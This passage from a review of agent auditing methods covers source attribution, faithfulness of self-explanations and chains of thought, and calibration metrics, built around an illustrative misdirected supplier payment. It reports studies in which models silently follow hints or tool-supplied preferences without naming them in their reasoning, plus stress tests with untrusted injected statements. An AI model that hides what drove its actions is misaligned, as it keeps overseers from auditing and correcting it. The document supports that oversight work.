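| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Failure propagation | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Parameter provenance | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The system is much worse than the commercial model at parameter-provenance questions, such as "Where did 2086 come from?" In 73% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. In one run, a retail agent found a customer's ZIP code in an old order and used it to update first a pending order and then the customer's account. When asked where the ZIP code in the account update came from, the system named the pending-order update instead of the old order. In the invented case, the equivalent error would be to name the agent's own line of reasoning, if that line repeated 2086. Sending every provenance question to the larger model,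 to choose among the proxies' top five candidates, raised accuracy to 51.5%, still well short of Sonnet's.

GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations and people checked them, but some are still open to dispute. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 questions they both examined. Across the whole benchmark, however, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the questions, always because another source was also plausible. Without the flagged questions, the system's lead over Sonnet shrinks to 2.5 percentage points (70.4% against 67.9%). If each relation is also given equal weight, Sonnet is slightly ahead.

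A more basic limit is that Liu and colleagues chose to address only the visible record, not the computation inside the acting model. For runs by an open-weight agent, they could use the agent's own model as the proxy and compare it with others. Two Granite models reproduced the agent's recorded actions far less often than the agent's own model did, yet ranked the annotated sources higher. This helps an auditor without access to the weights, but if a model that would have acted differently can score better than the one that acted, a high score is poor evidence about what happened inside the agent.

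If a method does well on such a benchmark, the auditor can claim that it usually finds the step a careful reader of the record would name, and can give its error rate for that type of question. But a good score doesn't show that the step influenced the agent's answer. If the agent had ignored the memory and copied 2086 from the note, a reader might still have annotated the memory as the source.

### Changing the evidence and watching the action

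Liao and colleagues designed an experiment that doesn't depend on a reader's opinion of the cause. They added one statement to the context of each of their 450 tasks, all of which had a known correct action. A line of text marked the statement as coming from a trusted current source in one version and an untrusted external source in the other. The statement's wording and position stayed the same, so they measured the effect of the stated authority alone.

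Some of the added statements supported the correct action and others competed with it. For example, in a task where the agent should have exchanged items, the competing statement called for cancelling the order. The researchers checked the choice of tool and two argument values in every task with five open-weight models, which gave 6,750 pairs for each kind of statement. Changing the source label changed the action in 5.4% of the competing pairs and 1.7% of the supporting ones. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points across the models.

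When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of the actions changed from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. Marking the statement untrusted therefore reduced its effect but did not remove it. The models were wrong in 6.7% of cases with no added statement, 9.5% with a competing statement marked untrusted, and 12.2% with the same statement marked trusted. These prompts included an explicit policy on which sources the agent could rely on. Without that policy, the error rate with a competing statement marked untrusted rose to 14.9%.

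In a second experiment, the researchers looked for reliance on unauthorised evidence that can go unnoticed when the model's action is correct. They ran each task with the full context, then without one piece of valid evidence, and then without that piece or any of the unauthorised competing evidence. They looked for cases where the model acted correctly in the first run, wrongly in the second and correctly in the third. In the baggage case described earlier, for example, the model entered two bags, then four, then two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 4.1%.

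That definition is demanding. After a valid piece of evidence was removed, also removing the unauthorised evidence changed the action in some way in 24.6% of the comparisons. Many of those changes mean little, because a task may no longer have a clear answer without some of its evidence. The right-wrong-right pattern also doesn't identify which unauthorised item was responsible, since the last step removes all of them together.

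An auditor who runs such an experiment can claim that a particular change to the evidence changes the decision at a measured rate in that model and context. This is more informative about the agent than agreement with an annotated trace, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Liao and colleagues deliberately filled their tasks with conflicting evidence and describe their percentages as stress-test results. Their source label was also only a line of text, and a real agent might treat a message differently if it actually arrived from an outside sender through an email tool.

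### Influence and permission

Attribution scores measure influence. Whether a source was allowed to have that influence depends on the organisation's rules, which no analysis of the model can supply. Liao and colleagues make this judgement separately for each part of an action. In one of their examples, an agent has to email a contract, and its context contains an out-of-date address. The old address has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it competes with the correct address when the agent chooses the recipient. Similarly, the unverified note could be a good reason for the procurement agent to look up the supplier without being an acceptable source for the account number.

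An agent can therefore take the correct action based on evidence that was not allowed to determine it, and deleting evidence can reveal this. Suppose the supplier had gone back to its old account and the register listed 2086 after all. If deleting the register entry left the payment unchanged, but deleting the note and the memory together made the agent stop and ask for an account number, the auditor would have good evidence that the agent hadn't relied on the register. A high score for the register entry would be no cause for concern, because the company wanted the register to influence the payment.

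Deciding which evidence is permitted is difficult even with written instructions. Three outside annotators applied Liao and colleagues' rules to 2,400 pairings of a piece of evidence with part of an action, and labelled each as valid, invalid, neutral or excluded. Their exact agreement was 67%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.608, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels they settled on matched the researchers' own in 78.9% of cases. Auditors who report reliance on unauthorised evidence should therefore quote the rule they applied, so that readers can question whether the evidence was permitted without disputing the measurement.

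The researchers also checked whether their interaction scores specifically pick out unauthorised evidence. They compared the results for the real labels with a permutation null, which shows what the scores would look like if the labels meant nothing. To build it, they shuffled the labels 500 times, keeping the number of each label the same. The excess mentioned earlier was 2.7 percentage points of the interaction strength for incomplete contexts, against −0.4 points near the complete context. When they compared unauthorised evidence only with other evidence that competed in the same role, the excess became a deficit of 1.8 points. The interaction scores seem to detect conflict between pieces of evidence, whether or not the sources were authorised.

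### Planted causes

The only way to know the correct attribution for certain is to build a test case around a known answer. The prompt-injection test of ContextCite did this, since the injected instruction was known in advance.

Shah used simulated runs to test a replay tool for agent failures. The tool goes back to one step, has the same model make that decision again, lets the run continue, and measures how much the share of bad outcomes changes. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so even an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still changes that share by more than sampling error, because the failure was already settled after that step.

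In a simulated three-step run where the middle step was decisive, the tool selected that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The tool gave those steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step roughly 0. The values added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. These toy cases show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they provide little evidence about how it performs on a long trajectory in which the same account number keeps reappearing.

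Repetition is a known weakness of training-data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. Attribution became less accurate when several documents repeated a fact or the data contained distracting documents. Much of the problem came from averaging scores over whole documents, because the evidence was usually in only a few tokens. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall, the share of the true documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points.

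The same design can be applied to agent trajectories, although those figures don't carry over. An auditor could plant an unused account number in copies of the procurement run, placing it in the note alone, in the memory alone, and in both. If the agent paid that account, the auditor would know where the number came from and could check whether the attribution method identified that source. Success would support a claim about how often the method finds planted causes of this kind. How well that claim extends to the real payment depends on how closely the planted cases resemble it.

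### Whether an explanation names the cue

Researchers use planted causes to test a model's own explanations as well. They ask a question with and without a cue, such as a user's suggested answer, and see whether the answer changes. They then check whether the explanation mentions the cue. Cheah, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, define the two quantities as follows:

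- Influence, I, is 1 if the cue changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation cites the cue and 0 if it doesn't.

A faithful explanation has M = I. Phi-CCT is the correlation between I and M over a set of questions. A model cannot raise its score by mentioning every cue or by mentioning none.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, applied this kind of test to eleven frontier models. Each model answered 1,708 trivia and misconception questions, some with a user's tentative suggestion attached, and ended each response with a line naming any information its answer relied on. To measure influence, they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in those four attempts.

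Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often it named suggestions that had mattered, and how often it left out those that hadn't. A model scores 50% if it always names the suggestion, never names it or guesses at random. The eleven models scored between 50% and 66%. Five of them show the range of behaviour.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it mattered | Named it when it did not | Balanced accuracy |
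|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 50% |

Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion less than a third of the time. GPT-5 mini named influential suggestions far more often, but it named suggestions that had made no difference almost as often, so its answers were no more useful to an auditor. The test was limited to questions with short answers and no agent actions. Because suggestions rarely changed these models' answers, each model's rate of naming influential suggestions is based on between 126 and 396 cases. Suggestions that left the answer unchanged may still have affected the model's internal processing.

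Auditors can also examine the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, often called a chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An auditor who sees only an agent's final message would therefore miss many acknowledgements that appear in its reasoning.

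However, these figures count keyword references, and a model can refer to a hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026), also by Young, counts a mention only if the reasoning shows that the hint was a reason for the answer. This excludes mentions that only dismiss the hint or independently verify it.

Agents get much of their information from tools, and their reasoning is less likely to mention the influence of information from this source. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of what the user would prefer. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers measured how often, when an answer followed the preference, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor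 the answer to it.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models were also less open when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Instructions to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. In seven models, they narrowed the difference between user and tool evidence in how often an answer silently followed the preference, but in four they widened it. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the models became less open about what the user had told them.

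This bears directly on the misdirected payment, because the note, the register entry and the stored memory all reached the agent through tools. But the experiment differs from a real run because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so the models were reacting to the result of a call they hadn't made. The reasoning was also judged by a language model, and a second judge from another company found the same pattern but gave noticeably different absolute rates. Most importantly, the experiment measured whether a decision was on record and didn't show that the cue caused the answer.

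### What a self-explanation can still support

Some researchers object that testers infer too much from a missing mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In its examples, hints change the steps of the reasoning, which then lead to a different answer. Suppose the procurement agent had written "This supplier has been paid at 2086 before, so the details are established." This line doesn't mention the note, but the note might have made the agent look for a reason to trust 2086, and the agent might then have acted on the reason it found. The reasoning would then leave out the note's influence but describe the last step accurately.

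*Thought Branches* (2025) offers a way to investigate where a hint influences a model's reasoning. The hint might distort one early sentence, affect how the model weighs the evidence later, or bias the reasoning slightly throughout. Researchers can restart the model many times from different points in its reasoning and see where the distribution of answers begins to shift. To use this method, an auditor needs a model that can resume from partly written reasoning, which many commercial services do not allow.

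*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, raises the opposite objection, that self-explanations deserve even less trust. It argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it arrived at that answer. It also considers existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for self-explanations, and notes that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse. If so, an auditor who asks an agent to explain itself may change the behavior they set out to study.

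There is also evidence that self-explanations are useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models predicted what a model would do in a related case, with or without seeing its explanation. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the poor results for naming cues, because an explanation can describe a model's general tendencies fairly well and still omit the suggestion that changed one answer. In an audit of a single payment, that omission matters more than how well the explanation describes general tendencies.

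Training can make models better at naming the cues that influenced them. Zhou and colleagues took four small open models, reran them without the cue to find out when it had mattered, and trained them on corrected versions of their own statements. Balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. Teaching one of the models to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning left the balanced accuracy of its final answer at 50%. The gains also depended on what the training covered. Training on user suggestions alone reduced the same model's accuracy for tool outputs from 72% to 53%. For high-stakes settings, Zhou and colleagues recommend using these statements alongside reruns without each piece of information, not in place of them.

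If an agent's explanations were mostly accurate in tests with planted cues, an auditor can report how often the agent named cues of that type and how often it blamed cues that had made no difference. The agent's statement that it took 2086 from memory is then a reasonable lead, with a known error rate for similar cases. The auditor would still have to test the statement by deleting the memory before reporting that memory as the source.

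## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches results

An auditor can judge the procurement agent's 95% confidence only against its record on many payments. A confidence score is calibrated if, among all decisions with confidence p, a share p are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p the agent reports

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, regardless of the agent's stated confidence. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is calibrated but inaccurate, while one that is right 99% of the time and always reports 70% is accurate but poorly calibrated. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct decisions above wrong ones. A company needs calibration to estimate its losses from wrong payments, and discrimination to pick out doubtful payments for a person to check.

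### Three measures of the same hundred payments

Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the agent's payments against the supplier register and finds the following.

| Stated confidence | Payments | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts decisions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

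ECE = 0.8 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.08

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (68 × 0.05² + 12 × 0.95² + 12 × 0.40² + 8 × 0.60²) / 100 = 0.158

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The 80 right and 20 wrong payments form 1,600 pairs. The right payment has higher confidence in 544 pairs and the two are tied in 912, so AUROC is (544 + 456) / 1,600 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

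The next table compares the agent's score with a constant 80% for every payment and with a corrected score that replaces each 95% with 85%.

| Score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 80% | 0.08 | 0.158 | 0.625 |
| Constant 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Agent's own, with 95% corrected to 85% | 80% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.625 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. If the company can review only 20 payments, it could use the agent's score to pick the 20 with 60% confidence and would find 8 of the 20 errors. With the constant score, it could only choose at random and would find 4 on average. Correcting the 95% to 85% fixes the calibration but doesn't change the ranking, so the 12 errors among the high-confidence payments are no easier to find.

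ECE therefore doesn't measure discrimination. It also doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident, changes with the choice of bins, and tends to be too high when bins contain few decisions. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. If the agent had reported 9.5% and 6% instead of 95% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.625.

The Brier score reflects both properties, which makes a single value hard to interpret. In the example, it is 0.160 for the base rate (0.8 × 0.2), plus 0.008 for miscalibration, minus 0.010 for separating safer payments from riskier ones. The agent's overconfidence cancels most of the benefit of that separation. The base rate also makes Brier scores hard to compare between tasks. If 99 of 100 payments were right, an agent that always stated 99% confidence would score about 0.01 without identifying any errors.

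### From one step to a whole run

A payment run often succeeds only if every step does. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent that reports 95% confidence at each step could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still mislead anyone who applies that figure to the whole run.

Steps are seldom independent, because each one builds on what the agent has already read and written. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show why calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the run, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If the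 second step instead succeeds only on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each step, but the run always fails. For ten steps at 95%, the chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, to 95%, if they always occur together.

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where they counted a step as correct if it did not move the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors in those steps. The observed share was 62%, because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

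Multiplying the agent's reported confidences is even riskier, because any overconfidence compounds. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer questions in chains of four, the expected calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. Multiplication is also valid only if one failed step ruins the run, but many agents can retry a failed tool call or change their plan.

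The outcome of a run also arrives late. The company may not learn that a payment went astray until the supplier complains. Even then, it can be unclear which steps to count as wrong. Reading an old account number from memory does no harm if the agent then uses the register. ALFWorld avoids this difficulty because it can calculate the distance to the goal after every step. There, the first error typically came a fifth to a third of the way through a run, depending on the model. Two models stated about 85% confidence in the wrong action, and only 10% and 8% of those runs succeeded.

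Trajectory-level calibration can be checked using only the final outcome of each run. At a given step, the agent or another model estimates the probability that the whole run will succeed. If the estimates are calibrated, then 80% of the runs given an 80% chance at that step, for example, will succeed. Lin and colleagues require this to hold separately at every step, among the runs that reach it, so that underconfidence at early steps cannot offset overconfidence at later ones.

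### Last, average and lowest confidence

The simplest way to score a whole run is to combine the confidences the agent reported at each step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares three scores: the last confidence, the average and the lowest. If the procurement agent had reported 90%, 70% and 95% at three steps, the last would be 95%, the average 85% and the lowest 70%. Using the last assumes that only the final decision matters, and using the lowest assumes that a run is as reliable as its weakest step.

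The researchers compared a standard agent, which alternates written reasoning with actions, with their own system, in which the agent states its confidence and doubts at every step and keeps both in memory. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it reconsiders, generates three alternatives and takes the action with the most confident support. Each agent attempted 140 tasks in ALFWorld and 140 in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

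| Benchmark and agent | Measure | Last | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard agent | ECE | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| | Brier | 0.258 | 0.272 | 0.236 |
| | AUROC | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| ALFWorld, full system | ECE | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.093 |
| | Brier | 0.218 | 0.198 | 0.176 |
| | AUROC | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.791 |
| WebShop, standard agent | ECE | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| | Brier | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.298 |
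| | AUROC | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| WebShop, full system | ECE | 0.188 | 0.215 | 0.210 |
| | Brier | 0.242 | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| | AUROC | 0.888 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

For the standard agent, using the lowest confidence from each run gave the best ECE on both benchmarks and the worst AUROC. Taking the lowest value brings an overconfident agent's scores down towards its real success rate, but it doesn't help distinguish good runs from bad ones. An auditor choosing which runs to inspect would do better with the last confidence.

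The standard agent's Brier scores are poor. It completed 63.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, so a constant forecast of 63.6% would have scored 0.232, better than any of its three scores. On WebShop it completed 29.3%, and a constant forecast of 29.3% would have scored 0.207. This comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because nobody knows the success rate in advance. Still, the last confidence was very good for ranking runs, but its values were further from the outcomes than a well-chosen constant.

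The full system looks much better calibrated, but it also completed more tasks (74.3% in ALFWorld and 42.9% in WebShop), and an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated just by succeeding more often. A version that kept its confidence and doubts in memory but never reconsidered gives a cleaner comparison, because its success rates were only about 2 percentage points above the standard agent's. The ECE of its last confidence still fell from 0.306 to 0.109 in ALFWorld and from 0.335 to 0.185 in WebShop. Keeping a record of earlier doubts therefore seems to reduce overconfidence.

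When agents reconsidered their decisions, their confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, partly because an agent sometimes reasoned its way into a wrong plan. If an agent becomes more confident after checking its own work, an auditor shouldn't treat that as evidence that the decision improved.

### A calibrator trained on whole trajectories

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, don't rely on what the agent says about its confidence. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), estimates the chance of success from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens:

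1. Run the agent on tasks with known answers and record the token probabilities at every step. This is possible only if the model's provider reveals them.
2. Summarise each trajectory as 48 numbers, or features. Nineteen describe how confidence changes between steps, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe how much confidence fluctuates within a step, and 5 describe the shape of the run, such as its number of steps.
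3. Label each run a success or a failure. A language model compared the final answers with the reference answers, so the labels contain some errors.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability: confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting. One version keeps all 48 features and the other drops those that contribute little.
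5. Test the fitted calibrator on runs that played no part in the fitting.

In the misdirected payment, a sudden fall in token probabilities after the register returned 4471 would show up in the first group of features. An average over the whole run could easily hide it.

HTC is deliberately simple because labelled agent runs are expensive. In a test with 100 to 400 runs, it had lower average error and much less variable results than five more flexible models, including two neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities.

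The main tests covered eight benchmarks, mostly with 500 tasks each. The table shows three of them: factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). The middle row in each group shows the average token probability in the last step after temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts one number to make all scores more or less extreme.

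| Benchmark | Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | HTC, fewer features | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Agent's stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last step, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | HTC, fewer features | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Agent's stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
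| | Last step, rescaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | HTC, fewer features | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

HTC is best on every measure, but the nature of its advantage varies by benchmark. On SimpleQA, the rescaled last step is almost as well calibrated, and HTC's main gain is in discrimination. On HLE, ECE falls from 0.656 to 0.031, while AUROC rises only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement in ECE probably comes from learning that the agent nearly always fails on these questions. Temperature scaling in its usual form can pull a high score down towards 50% but never below it, so it was a weak baseline for a task with a low success rate.

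Zhang and colleagues also pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks to see which features mattered. All 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.843, and each group of features alone gave between 0.78 and 0.83. The five features describing the shape of the run reached 0.78 without token probabilities. The pooled AUROC is higher than that on any single benchmark, which suggests that the calibrator was partly identifying which benchmark a run came from. That would help it separate easy tasks from hard ones, but not find the wrong payment among a hundred similar ones.

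In a final test, Zhang and colleagues trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and applied it to an eighth, GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require planning and several tools. It had a lower ECE than a calibrator trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Forecasting 50% for every run gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the general calibrator was barely better than that. Zhang and colleagues present the ECE as a promising sign for a universal calibrator, but the other two measures make the case much weaker. Whether a calibrator also works for new agents is a separate question.

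### Forecasts that drift during a run

All the results so far use one score per run. Lin and colleagues instead asked agents at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed, and compared the answers with the outcomes. They used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, and tasks from ALFWorld. Agents had at most six steps for each HotpotQA question and 50 for each ALFWorld task. The gap in this table is stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

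| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in a run, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. This is partly because the easy runs have often finished by then, but the agents did not lower their confidence to match. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen on the same questions but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps of 0.248, compared with 0.125 for Qwen.

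Qwen's ECE of 0.125 is misleading because it averages over steps where the model was too cautious and steps where it was much too confident. Lin and colleagues recalibrated Qwen's forecasts with a single correction for all steps. The ECE fell to 0.028, which looks close to perfect, but the overconfidence hardly changed in the late steps, when a company would have its last chance to stop a payment.

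They also compared the agents' forecasts with those of a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, the baseline did better on all three measures.

| Score | Qwen3.5-9B: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
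| Number of steps so far | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so its forecasts tended to be higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. Recalibration gave it an almost perfect ECE by making its forecasts nearly constant. The result resembles the constant 80% forecast in the worked example, but it comes from a real agent and a standard correction. Anyone who looked only at ECE would have ranked Llama's recalibrated forecasts best in the table.

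The step count predicted outcomes well in ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue towards the limit. It was much less informative on the short HotpotQA runs. Gemini's forecasts ranked those runs better than the step count did, but for Qwen2.5-32B the difference was too small to be conclusive. An auditor would have to repeat this comparison for each kind of work an agent does, and should use only information available when the forecast was made. The final length of a run, for instance, predicts failure well but isn't known until the run is over.

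An agent can also be underconfident in one respect and overconfident in another. In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about individual steps but overconfident about the whole run in its later stages. Good calibration on steps is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration on whole runs, and vice versa.

These experiments are the most detailed evidence so far on how agents' forecasts change within a run, but they cover only two agent tasks, and the long runs came from fairly small open models. Lin and colleagues also reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. They found no shared collection of agent runs from different fields for comparing confidence estimates under the same rules.

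### Which payments to count

Position in the run is only one way to group an agent's decisions, and it may not be the most important one for a company. Suppose the procurement agent has made 1,000 payments, each at 95% confidence.

| Group | Payments | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's account unchanged | 950 | 931 | 98% | −3 points |
| Supplier's account changed | 50 | 19 | 38% | +57 points |
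| All payments | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 0 |

Over all payments, the agent is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. But it is wrong more often than right when a supplier has changed its account, and these are the payments a fraudster would try to imitate. The ECE is still 0 because every payment has the same confidence and falls into the same bin, where the agent's overconfidence on these payments cancels out its underconfidence on the others.

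The payment to 2086 belongs to both the second group and the whole set, so the record supports either 95% or 38% as the success rate for payments like it. It also belongs to other groups, such as payments with an unverified note attached. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. An event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the data alone do not determine which class to use.

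Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because narrow classes contain few cases. With 19 right out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 25% to 51%. If only four of those payments also came with an unverified note, the auditor could learn very little from their success rate. The narrowest possible class contains only the payment being audited, and its success rate is 0% because the agent got that payment wrong.

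Small groups also make chance variation look like miscalibration. Lin and colleagues simulated a forecast that was perfectly calibrated at every step, and the worst step's ECE was still typically 2.2 times the overall ECE. The ratio for Qwen's stated forecasts on HotpotQA was 2.3, which alone is not evidence of a problem. The signed gap showed the drift that this ratio missed, and it needs fewer cases than a binned ECE. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap for each group, along with the group's size.

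A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a score to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Lin and colleagues regard it as a stronger test than their own but did not apply it, because dividing the runs by both confidence and step would have left too few in each group. Multicalibration also doesn't specify which groups to include. For the procurement agent, the auditor could start with the cases where the company's rule about the supplier register matters most, which are those where a supplier's account has changed or another source contradicts the register. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, whoever runs the analysis can keep redrawing them to make the agent look calibrated or miscalibrated.

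## Sources of confidence and checks on calibration results

After choosing which payments to group together, an auditor still has to choose which confidence score to test, and the agent's own 95% is only one option.

| Source | How an auditor would get it for the payment to 2086 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the agent how likely the payment details are to be correct | The agent's output |
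| Token probabilities | Look up the probability the model gave to 2086 when it wrote the call | A provider that reveals probabilities |
| Agreement (self-consistency) | Repeat the decision five times and count how often 2086 comes back | Several extra runs |
| Trained predictor | Fit a model to past payments with known outcomes and apply it to this one | Labelled outcomes |
| Second model | Have another model score the recorded call | The agent's context and a second model |

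Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement all come from the agent's own model. Lin and colleagues point out that some uncertainty comes from tools and the environment, which introspection cannot estimate. If the finance department had typed the wrong account into the register, the agent could copy it with near-certainty on all three measures and the money would still go to the wrong place.

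### Stated numbers, token probabilities and agreement

A model's stated confidence is the easiest confidence score to get, but often the least informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

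Part of the problem is that a written number discards information. Suppose a model is about to write the digit after "0." and gives 60% probability to 9 and 40% to 5. It will most likely write 0.9. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests a score that averages over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, with each digit standing for the midpoint of its range. In this example, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79.

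An auditor can also estimate confidence from the token probabilities of the decision itself, but needs a rule for combining them. If an account number takes four tokens at 90% each, their product is 66%, while their geometric mean is 90%. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that such scores depend on this rule and that the wording and length of an answer can distort them.

Agreement between reruns measures confidence without needing probabilities. If four of five reruns enter 2086, the confidence is 80%. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) cites an audit that found agreement least reliable for overconfident frontier models.

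Sethi also separates the claims that a confidence score ranks answers well, that it helps decide which answers to withhold, and that acting on it corrects answers. In a test with a small model, agreement across reworded prompts had an AUROC of 0.990, but a program that replaced low-agreement answers changed no outcomes and used 4.32 times as many model calls. In another test, the program could have corrected at most four wrong answers, too few for a statistically significant result, which needed six changes. Both sets of tests were small, but the same limit applies to any test with too few correctable errors. An auditor who reads that a confidence check made no difference should ask how many errors it could have fixed.

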